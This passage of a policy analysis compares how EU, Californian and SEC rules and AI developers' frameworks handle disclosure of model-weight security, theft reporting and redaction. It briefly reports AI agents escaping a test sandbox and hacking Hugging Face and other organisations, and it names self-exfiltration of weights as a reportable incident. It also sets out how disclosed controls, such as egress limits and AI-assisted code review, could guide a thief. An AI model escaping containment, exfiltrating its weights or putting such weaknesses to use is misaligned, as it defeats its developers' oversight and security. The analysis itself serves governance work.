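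The article has several exceptions. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could alert national agencies to a theft of weights. People must still provide information that a member state's criminal law requires. The Commission can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection, which could one day allow it to exchange information with California. Trade secrets are also not protected in the cases that EU trade-secrets law exempts, such as journalism and revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

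California exempted its incident reports from public-records requests, but Article 78 contains no such exemption. Under a 2001 regulation, people in the EU can request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, but it may have to release commercially sensitive material if there is an overriding public interest. A description of how a company protects its weights should fall under the public security exception. If the Commission relied on commercial interests alone, it would have to weigh secrecy against the public interest, and a court could review its decision.

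### Reporting a theft within five days

Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion is enough, and the duty applies even if nobody is harmed. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Opening the file without permission could therefore be reportable even if nobody copied it.

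A signatory that discovered a foreign intelligence service copying its weights would therefore have to tell the AI Office within five days, but none of the three American states would require a report. The Code allows ten days for reporting a death and two for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. The analysis of the underlying cause can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An account of how a theft happened also describes the weakness that made it possible, and the first report may reach the regulator before the developer has fixed that weakness. A second thief who stole the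 report could then exploit the same weakness.

This duty is much weaker for companies that have not signed. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but its definition covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A company that has not signed could argue that a quiet theft of weights is none of these.

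### The requests of August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, shortly after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. Foo (2026) of Reuters reported on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission.

Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

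Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. They asked about cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how companies monitor models after release. Officials in the three American states have no routine way to ask such questions about implementation.

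Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright. Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright requests alone, so it is unclear how many companies had to explain their security. The Commission at first refused to name any recipient. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests to Chinese companies matter because the major Chinese developers have not signed the Code, so the AI Office can't count on receiving their reports automatically.

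Accounts differ on how binding the requests are. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, while Mätzler notes that their title was "Simple request for information". According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also played them down as simple requests. Euractiv's account reconciles the two descriptions fairly well. Companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission can fine them for silence only after it has sent a further request. A developer could therefore ignore the first letter with little risk.

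The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. According to Mondaq, misleading answers can also lead to fines, so a developer that did reply would have good reason to be accurate.

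The AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of a Euronews report. If that is accurate, it suggests that the regulator does not already get everything it needs from signatories. One possible reason is that the incidents happened during testing, and a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree. If the Act does not cover them, the AI Office would also have a weaker position on the weights of models still in development. The Commission has taken a broad view of signatories' obligations.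 In April 2026, Regnier said that Anthropic's commitment to the Code obliged it to assess and reduce risks from services whether or not it offered them in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

### Leaks, staff and workload

A regulator that holds the unredacted security reports of most leading developers is an obvious target for a state intelligence service, which could learn from one break-in what would otherwise take several break-ins. Security specialists raised a similar worry about the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect the information it holds, but this duty does not prevent theft. The Code may help a little more, because it requires developers to provide "access", through a secure channel if the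 AI Office specifies one. Officials could therefore read the most sensitive pages on the developer's own systems, as auditors in Illinois may have to, and keep no copy.

The invented weak wall, which was too dangerous to publish, shows when filing is worth the risk. Suppose the company tells only the AI Office, which has a 30 per cent chance of forcing a repair that lowers the risk by one percentage point. A capable attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing and using the file, which would raise the risk by two points. On average, filing lowers the risk by 0.30 points through repair and raises it by 0.10 through theft, so the weights become safer. Filing would raise the risk overall if the chance of theft and use exceeded 15 per cent. That limit would fall to 1.5 per cent if officials rarely had time to read the file and forced a repair only 3 per cent of the time. A regulator that collects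 security reports without acting on them may therefore make weights less safe.

The number of staff therefore matters for security. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, citing Virkkunen's reply to a question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. As with auditors in Illinois, people who work on AI safety may not be experts in weight security, so probably fewer than 40 can judge a company's defences. But only a few companies have to file these reports, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and launched a tool for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew about a faulty override tool could report it there if the Model Report left it out.

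Developers have publicly complained more about who writes the rules than about leaks. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry-led standards, alongside government oversight, could keep up with fast-changing practice and prevent a "race to the bottom". The Code already allows part of this, since developers can substitute their own security measures for the listed ones. It also limits paperwork by letting developers refer to earlier filings instead of repeating them, cover several models in one report when they can't explain them separately, and give less detail if they are small companies. Describing existing defences should be a modest burden for a company that can afford to train one of these models. Building the defences costs far more, but that cost comes from the duty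 to protect the weights rather than the duty to report.

The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. It would then depend less on what developers choose to report about their models' behaviour. The tests would reveal little about how a company protects its weights, and if they required a copy of the weights, the Commission would have to protect that copy too.

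## What developers publish and withhold about the security of their weights

Neither California nor the European Union specifies how much detail about weight security a developer must publish, so companies decide for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists the security of model weights among the elements they share. Sorting developers' statements by level of detail (the aim, the control, its implementation and its known weaknesses) therefore distinguishes them better than checking whether they cover the subject, since most large developers do.

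### The frameworks now in force

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and said that it complied.

The documents in the table are newer. Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, the same day as *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, and xAI (2026) put a new version of its framework into effect on 30 June. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

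| Developer | What it promises about weights | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protections at least as strong as those of May 2025, including "a number of noteworthy security controls" | Aim, with the controls in a separate report |
| OpenAI | Encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as "multi-party approval" | Control, without naming the attackers |
| Google | A recommended security level for each critical capability, or security that Google "otherwise" assesses as adequate | Aim, with a few examples of controls |
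| Meta | "An overview of our approach to model weight security" in its report on each new frontier model | Aim and control, promised model by model |
| xAI | Defences against "sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors", using encryption and access controls | Aim, with a few controls |

OpenAI uses one document as both its framework under California's SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. The document lists many controls, including limits on how fast anyone can draw on the weights through internal tools, inspections of the buildings that house them, screening of employees and contractors, and incident response "27/7/365" (presumably 24/7/365). But it does not name the attackers these controls should stop, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI is preparing for a lone amateur or an intelligence service. Some of the wording also commits OpenAI to nothing.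 For example, the document says OpenAI "may" monitor and log the granting of access, so an employee who found that nobody kept those logs could not point to a broken rule.

xAI does the reverse. It names the most dangerous kind of attacker but only a handful of controls: encryption, access according to an employee's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. Any careful bank has all three. The promise about attackers is also weaker than it looks, because xAI undertakes to "maintain a documented Security Goal" that identifies them and to review it every year. It could keep that promise with defences that a capable state would get through. The term "Security Goal" comes from the EU Code, so xAI's European obligations have probably shaped what it tells everyone else.

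Under its own standard, Google can go ahead with a model that has a critical capability if the model's weights have the recommended level of security, or if Google judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. A reasonable argument for this is that extra protection for Google's model does less good if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal. Google also notes that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. However, outsiders can't check the comparison, because developers don't publish how well they protect their weights. If every company adopted the same clause, each could also justify weak security by pointing to the others.

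Anthropic is unusually frank about the difference between the security it recommends for the industry and the security it promises on its own. For models that could substitute for scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state intelligence services. Its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as those of May 2025, which it did not design to stop such operations. State-backed attackers can learn from this that Anthropic does not promise to keep them out. RAND had already said much the same about the whole industry, so publishing the gap probably gives attackers little help, and it lets legislators see that the company does not expect to close the gap alone.

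### Voluntary policies and legal documents

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it handles laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI similarly has a Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company itself decides what is safe, and a Frontier Governance Framework, which translates relevant parts of the first for regulators.

For weights, the difference matters most while a model is in development. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing a new version of that document. SB 53 requires a developer to justify material changes to its frontier AI framework,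 and OpenAI identifies the other document as that framework. The company could therefore argue that SB 53 does not require it to justify changes to the Preparedness Framework. California could answer that OpenAI says the two documents "together" describe its practices.

A company that moves a promise to a voluntary document still may not lie about whether it is keeping that promise, because SB 53 bans false statements. Anthropic had argued that a law should explicitly forbid labs to lie about complying with their own frameworks. But SB 53 punishes a company for later dropping a promise only if the promise was in its legally required framework.

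The more specific descriptions of weight security tend to appear outside the legal documents. OpenAI (2025) said it had published "high-level details" of the security architecture of its research supercomputers. Anthropic published its most detailed account, a report, about four months before SB 53 became law.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was this dangerous and adopted the protections as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers both misuse by customers and theft of the weights.

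In the section on theft, Anthropic said it aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, hacktivists, and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It did not claim to stop states that targeted it specifically, or about ten non-state groups with similar resources. It listed six routes a thief might take, such as infecting an employee's laptop or tampering with software the company uses, and described some of its "more than 100 new controls".

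| What Anthropic disclosed | What it left out | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, still "preliminary" | The limit itself, and when it would fall | A reason to act soon |
| Any employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires | Who can approve, and for how long | Knowledge that one stolen password is not enough |
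| Staff devices run only approved software | The list, and the supplier | Very little |
| Extra review of some code changes, with Claude helping to review routine ones | What counts as routine | A possible place to hide a malicious change |
| Some controls have "exceptions and bypasses" | How many there are, and where | Confirmation of a safe guess |

The data limit is the most unusual control on the list, and Anthropic called it experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet low enough. Anthropic did not give the rate, which determines how long a theft would take. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 28 hours, whereas at 10 kilobytes a second it would take more than three years. Engineers would call both limits "egress bandwidth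 controls", so the name gives almost no indication of how well the control works.

A thief who read this in May 2025 would have had a reason to hurry. The report also explains that unusual bandwidth use can trigger a block, which is a reason to copy slowly once inside, but a professional would have done that anyway. Competitors gained more, because they could act on what Anthropic had learned without knowing its numbers. Anthropic explained that setting bandwidth limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intruders. It added that the limits would help it prepare to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. This fits the case in Swire's model where disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little.

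The approval rule resembles the two-person rule at the invented company in earlier sections, but Anthropic left out the details that made that company's description dangerous: the number of approvers, the supplier of the login service and how long access lasts. Anthropic had also discussed the rule publicly in July 2023, so an intelligence service would have known about it for nearly two years.

The sentence about code review revealed more. A thief who wanted to slip malicious code into Anthropic's systems would learn from it that an AI model helps check minor updates to changes people have already approved, especially in less sensitive files. The thief might then try to disguise a harmful change as one of these updates. Anthropic wrote that Claude adds to the review, so a person may still look at every change, and an insider would already know how the process works. But the public would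 have learned nearly as much if Anthropic had reported only that sensitive code receives extra review.

Anthropic's admission about exceptions is the closest any of these companies comes to disclosing a weakness. The company planned to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and to track better whether staff dealt with them on time. Every large organisation has such exceptions, so a thief gains little from learning that they exist and would still have to find one. The public learns that a list of controls overstates how consistently a company applies them. This benefit seems to outweigh the help to thieves, which suggests that companies can write about weaknesses in general terms more often than they do.

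Anthropic left out two more facts that would be useless to thieves but useful to other readers. It reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, and had expected 5 to 10 per cent. In a company of 1,000 people, reclassifying three of them would bring the figure below 5 per cent, so an auditor would want to know which roles Anthropic counted. Anthropic also wrote that outside audits had produced "important suggestions" for improving the design of its controls, but not what they were or whether it had adopted them all. It could probably have published the suggestions it had already carried out, since those gaps no longer existed.

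### What omission hides

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security under 17 headings, which are still on the page that records changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it had balanced transparency against the need to protect sensitive details. Even so, some of the plans were more specific than the later report. They included regular sweeps of its premises for hidden listening devices, and honeypots that contain fake model weights.

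The May 2025 report mentions honeypots but not the fake weights or the sweeps. Anthropic may have carried out both plans and decided to write less about them, or it may have dropped one. The public can't tell, because the report doesn't mark where details were left out. The data limits are missing from the 2024 plans but prominent in 2025, so a measure's absence from a list is not good evidence that a company doesn't use it.

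None of the security passages discussed so far contains a marked redaction. OpenAI calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive", and Anthropic said it summarised most of its controls because space was limited and security professionals are familiar with them. Both companies may also have wanted to keep some details secret, but neither had to say so, because SB 53's redaction rules don't apply to details that a company never wrote into the document.

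A redacted sentence would often be more useful than a vague one. Anthropic could have written, "No more than [removed] can leave these systems in an hour." Readers would know that the company had set a definite limit, an auditor could check it, and an employee who saw it raised tenfold could report a broken promise. A thief would learn no more than from the vague sentence Anthropic published. Companies may prefer vagueness because a visible redaction prompts questions and a definite limit is easier to break.

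### The redaction rules that companies have written for themselves

Some companies have published rules for redacting their reports on individual models. Meta promises to make these reports as detailed as possible and to redact only to protect trade secrets or "as appropriate under law". It also promises to explain redactions as far as it can "without creating undue risk". These rules are close to California's, but "as appropriate under law" could cover any ground on which a statute permits redaction, including cybersecurity.

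Since version 3 of its policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the protections in place, including security, and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic can redact material for reasons including, but "not limited to", legal requirements, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

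| | SB 53, for frameworks and transparency reports | Anthropic, for Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A closed list, which includes cybersecurity | An open list, with public safety the nearest to cybersecurity |
| Marking | The developer describes the character of each redaction, as far as the concerns behind it permit | Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists |
| Reasons | Required, with the same qualification | An aim, often in general terms |
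| Who sees the full text | Nobody outside the company has a right to | At least 200 employees, and outside reviewers in some cases |

Anthropic promises to disclose redactions in its Risk Reports. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving its protections, including security. The Roadmap is released "in redacted form", but the policy does not commit Anthropic to marking the cuts. If the published version has no security goal about insiders, readers may not be able to tell whether Anthropic has no such goal or removed it. Anthropic could fix this by extending its promise to the Roadmap.

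Employees provide some protection against misleading redactions. Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted one to all staff with regular clearance, and it notes in its policy that readers of the complete report can object if the public version hides something important. But a spy would need to recruit only one reader of the complete report to see it. Sharing it this widely would be reckless if it described how each control works. A report that discusses controls and their effectiveness in general terms gives the spy much less, and the people best placed to notice a false statement can still read it.

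### Outside reviewers and the fuller text

Anthropic may withhold information from outside reviewers only when necessary to comply with legal prohibitions or to keep its legal rights, such as the right to treat a document as confidential. It rules out withholding a passage merely because it is sensitive or might leak. An Illinois official who asks for an audit report can receive a redacted copy, so a private reviewer chosen by Anthropic may learn more about its defences than the state does.

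Reviewers must judge the redactions as well as the risks. They should publish whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests with the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report. They have 30 days to comment. They can publish any concern that doesn't reveal confidential material, including concerns about how Anthropic has treated them.

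The policy requires this review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is, broadly, one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions, and the company's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether this is the case. For a less capable model, Anthropic could remove every sentence about weight security and the policy would not require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still ask for one, and since April 2026 it has also approved the choice of reviewers.

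Its rules on independence are stricter than those in the Illinois law. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend for its income on Anthropic and similar companies. The people involved can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The rules on expertise are weaker, as they are in Illinois. Reviewers must have experience testing what AI models can do and tend to do, and Anthropic may send different sections to different specialists, but the rules don't require any of them to know about computer security.

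In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports and the Roadmap as gains in transparency but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment, since no organisations or procedures for it are well established yet.

### What outsiders can catch

Anthropic publishes each version of its policy, usually with the changes marked, so readers can easily find changes in wording. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote on insiders. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the security standard had to stop. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

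This change is larger than it sounds because the definition of "sophisticated" depends on access, not skill. An employee counts as a sophisticated insider if they have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. At the invented company, the amended standard would therefore cover a skilled hacker in the marketing department, who is a basic insider, but not an engineer who could open the weights, even one with no talent for deception.

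The exclusion also weakens the promise to stop criminals. Anthropic still listed criminal groups among the attackers that ASL-3 should defeat, but an engineer with access who took a gang's bribe would be the kind of insider that the footnote excludes. RAND considered bribery one of the better options for such a gang.

Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" and stated in the footnote that it was committed to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. It could also argue that its practice exceeded its commitment, because its approval rule makes theft harder for any one engineer acting alone. But outsiders can hold the company only to its commitment, and after the change, a bribed engineer who stole the weights would not have shown that the standard had failed. The EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, requires a security goal that covers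 insiders, so Anthropic's European obligations now go further than the ASL-3 footnote did.

Under SB 53, a developer would have to justify a similar change to the framework the law requires only if the change was material, so a company that considered it minor might publish no reasons. The footnote suggests that legislators should not leave that judgement entirely to the developer, since a few words about who counts as an insider can mean the standard no longer covers the most likely thief.

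A larger dispute followed when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and version 3 dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic argued in the policy itself that if a careful developer paused alone while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that this had not yet happened. GovAI's researchers thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, though they worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

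Both disputes concern changes to a policy's text. Outsiders find it much harder to catch a company that leaves its policy unchanged but doesn't follow it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy, such as finishing a round of evaluations three days late. None of the four concerned weight security, and readers of the policy would have had little chance of discovering them on their own.

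Journalists sometimes find that a developer has broken its published policy. In the week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had done so. The Act was not yet in force, so California could not have penalised the company. A similar report today could lead to a penalty if the broken promise was in the framework that the law requires.

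Accidents can also reveal differences between what a developer publishes and what it does. OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 framework, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is an isolated environment, and restricted egress limits what can leave it, which helps to keep in weights as well as agents. About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The escape did not necessarily break the promise, because "by default" allows exceptions and a test may need some connection to the internet. But the promise is specific enough for investigators to ask the company who approved the exception, if there was one, which they could not have asked about a promise of "appropriate" security.

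## Public companies: how the roadmap objection changed the SEC's cybersecurity rule

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file annual reports and prompt notices of important events with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and anyone can read them online. In March 2022 the SEC proposed requiring these filings to describe how each company manages cybersecurity and what happened in any serious attack. Many companies objected that these descriptions would guide attackers, and in July 2023 the SEC adopted a narrower rule. The rule does not mention model weights, but it covers listed AI developers such as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

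The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to one (Tonkovic, 2022, *SEC proposes to mandate cybersecurity disclosures by public companies*). The SEC (2022) wanted investors to be better informed about how companies manage cybersecurity risks and to be notified of attacks promptly. Its staff had published disclosure guidance since 2011, but companies still disclosed different things in different places, and some disclosed nothing.

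### The objection

The SEC (2023) received more than 150 comment letters, according to the text accompanying its final rule. It cites 27 of them for the worry that the annual description of security would help attackers. Most of the 27 came from trade associations for companies that would have to write the descriptions, but one came from Federated Hermes, an investment manager that reads such filings.

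Some commenters warned that announcing an attack while it continued would tip off the intruder. Others said that it would draw in new attackers, who might then try the same weakness on other customers of the same supplier. Some objected to disclosing whether the company had repaired the damage, because admitting that it had not would invite another attack. One commenter opposed requiring companies to disclose that they had no security policies, because criminals look for easy targets.

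The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* says that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, supported the proposal to have companies describe their risk management but was concerned about having them announce attacks they had not yet contained.

### The annual description

The annual description falls under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of what public companies must disclose. The table compares the two versions of Item 106's section on risk management.

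| Topic | Proposed in March 2022 | Adopted in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Describe any "policies and procedures" for identifying and managing cybersecurity threats | Describe any "processes" for assessing, identifying and managing material risks, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them |
| Risk assessment | Whether the company has a programme, and what it consists of | Whether and how the processes form part of the company's general risk management |
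| Outside assessors, consultants and auditors | Whether the company uses them | The same, without names or a description of their services |
| Suppliers | Policies for overseeing them, including how security affects the choice of supplier and the contract | Whether the company has processes to oversee and identify these risks |
| Preventing and detecting attacks | Whether the company does anything to prevent, detect and limit them | Dropped |
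| Recovery plans | Whether the company has them | Dropped |
| Lessons from earlier attacks | Whether they led to changes in policies or technology | Dropped |
| Effect on the business | Whether cybersecurity risks and attacks have affected results or are likely to | The same, if the effect is material |

The SEC also cut back the governance section. Companies must describe how the board oversees cybersecurity and which managers are responsible for it, but not how often the board and those managers discuss it.

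The SEC therefore removed most of the disclosures that would have revealed controls. It also removed the question about earlier attacks, because the answers might have revealed weaknesses. The remaining requirements are mainly about how a company organises its cybersecurity. If the invented company with the two-person rule were listed, it could write that a security chief assesses risks, that outside testers help, that somebody checks suppliers and that the board gets regular briefings. It would not have to mention the two-person rule or the override. But if it had cancelled that year's outside test to save money, it could not safely write that outside testers help.

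The SEC's rule requires less disclosure than California requires of large AI developers, so a listed developer that must also publish a framework will reveal more about its defences in the framework than in its annual report.

### The report of an attack

A company must report a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The proposed and final rules both gave a company four business days to file after deciding that an incident was material, rather than after discovering it.

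| Topic | Proposed in March 2022 | Adopted in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the company discovered the incident, and whether it is continuing | The material aspects of its timing |
| What happened | A brief description of its nature and scope | The material aspects of its nature and scope |
| Data | Whether anyone stole, altered, accessed or misused data | No separate requirement |
| Effect | The effect on operations | The material impact, or likely impact, on the company, including its finances |
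| Repair | Whether the company has finished or started it | Dropped |
| Technical detail | An assurance, outside the form, that companies need not give it | The same assurance as an instruction in the form |
| Deciding whether it is material | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | "Without unreasonable delay" |
| Postponement for national security | None, though the SEC asked for views | Allowed if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk |

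Instruction 4 lets a company leave out "specific or technical information" about its planned response, its systems and possible vulnerabilities, but only where the detail would impede its response or repairs. This exception would not cover a description of a weakness the company has already fixed, but the company could still leave that out if investors didn't need it.

Unlike a developer that redacts its framework in California, a company that relies on the instruction does not have to mark or explain what it leaves out.

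The Attorney General can postpone a report for up to 30 days, and then for another 30, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add 60 more days for a national security risk, for a total of 120. Any further delay would need an exemption from the SEC. Other agencies can ask the Attorney General for a delay. So the company decides which technical details to omit, but it needs the government's agreement to delay reporting the incident. This division is sensible because a company has an interest in hiding an embarrassing theft.

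### Why the SEC accepted part of the objection

The SEC agreed that extensive disclosure of how a company defends itself "has the potential to advantage threat actors". It replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes" in the rule, partly to avoid disclosure of operational details that attackers could use. It also reasonably rejected a suggestion that companies name their outside security firms, because doing so could make the companies more vulnerable.

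The SEC's reasoning on other points had little to do with attackers. Two commenters wanted companies to disclose whether a third party had audited their cybersecurity programmes. The SEC refused for reasons similar to those it gave for not requiring numerical measures of risk, where it said that nobody had identified a suitable measure. But whether an audit took place is a yes-or-no fact, and disclosing it would help a thief very little. It may be the most useful fact a company could publish for readers who can't inspect its defences.

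The SEC would not let companies keep an incident secret until they had repaired the damage. It argued that the shortened report no longer contained the kind of detail attackers could exploit. It accepted that announcing an incident might still tip off an intruder, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk. It also noted that some companies already made such announcements.

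Secrecy also lets a hacker who has broken into a company profit from knowing something that shareholders don't. The hacker can sell borrowed shares before the news comes out and buy them back more cheaply afterwards. Employees and suppliers who hear of the attack can do the same, though it may be illegal. The SEC cited figures for 2021 in which companies took 42 days on average to discover a breach and a further 80 to disclose it, which leaves plenty of time to trade. One commenter objected that a fixed deadline could also help hackers by making the announcement date more predictable. The SEC conceded that this would reduce the rule's benefit if hackers could predict when a company would decide that an attack was material.

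Coordinated disclosure of software flaws holds back the details until after the repair. The SEC instead requires a prompt report with few details. A company that lacked some of the required information at first must amend its report later, but it never has to publish how the attacker got in. This suits shareholders, who mostly need to know how much the attack will cost, but it is much less useful to other companies that want to avoid the same mistake.

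Some commenters proposed that companies file privately with the SEC during a police investigation and publish the report afterwards. The SEC did not adopt this. Its own filing system had been breached in 2016, so a private filing would not have been entirely safe.

### A theft of weights under the rule

A listed developer might have to report a theft of weights that injured nobody, because reporting under the SEC's rule depends only on whether the incident matters to shareholders. The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave out such thefts.

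One of the SEC's examples fits the theft of model weights quite well. A company whose intellectual property has been stolen may not be harmed immediately, but it may foresee harm as the thief passes the property on, so it can decide that the theft is material before the harm occurs. The SEC also expects a company that has lost its "crown jewels" to decide whether the loss is material without waiting for a complete investigation.

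The company would still make the first judgement. A firm that earns most of its money from advertising could argue that its shareholders would hardly notice the loss of one model. The SEC would answer that a company must also consider non-financial factors, including the nature of the harm to customers and others. It deliberately set no financial threshold because one would miss damage to a company's reputation. A developer whose shares are not publicly traded generally has no duty to disclose under the rule, even if its model is dangerous.

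A rule written for investors could therefore reveal a theft that the AI safety laws would leave hidden. But it covers only public companies, so legislators who want to know about stolen weights shouldn't rely on it.

### Have filings helped attackers?

The SEC could not quantify the extra risk from disclosure because it had no data. Two academic studies came closest to measuring it.

He Li, Won Gyun No and Tawei Wang (2018) measured how specific the cybersecurity warnings in companies' filings were, for example by how much each warning's wording differed from other companies' warnings. They found no statistically significant relation between specificity and later incidents, and wrote that they had found no evidence for the roadmap claim. Wang, Karthik Kannan and Jackie Rees Ulmer (2013) had found that companies whose warnings used terms about processes were less likely to later announce a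 breach than companies that wrote in general terms.

Neither result shows that detail is harmless. Companies were largely free to choose how much to write, and those with good defences may have been more willing to describe them. If detail attracted a few extra attacks and good defences stopped them, the data could look the same. The texts were also warnings to investors, which rarely name a login service or list the people who can approve access. At most, the studies suggest that publishing the aim of a defence and a general account of it does little damage. They don't test what happens when a company publishes how a control works or where it fails.

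The SEC cautioned that both studies cover a period when disclosure was mostly voluntary, and that its rule would make the descriptions more detailed and more alike. An attacker could compare hundreds of similar paragraphs to find the company with the weakest processes, as a thief could with AI developers' published aims. The SEC hoped that dropping the more specific questions would reduce this risk.

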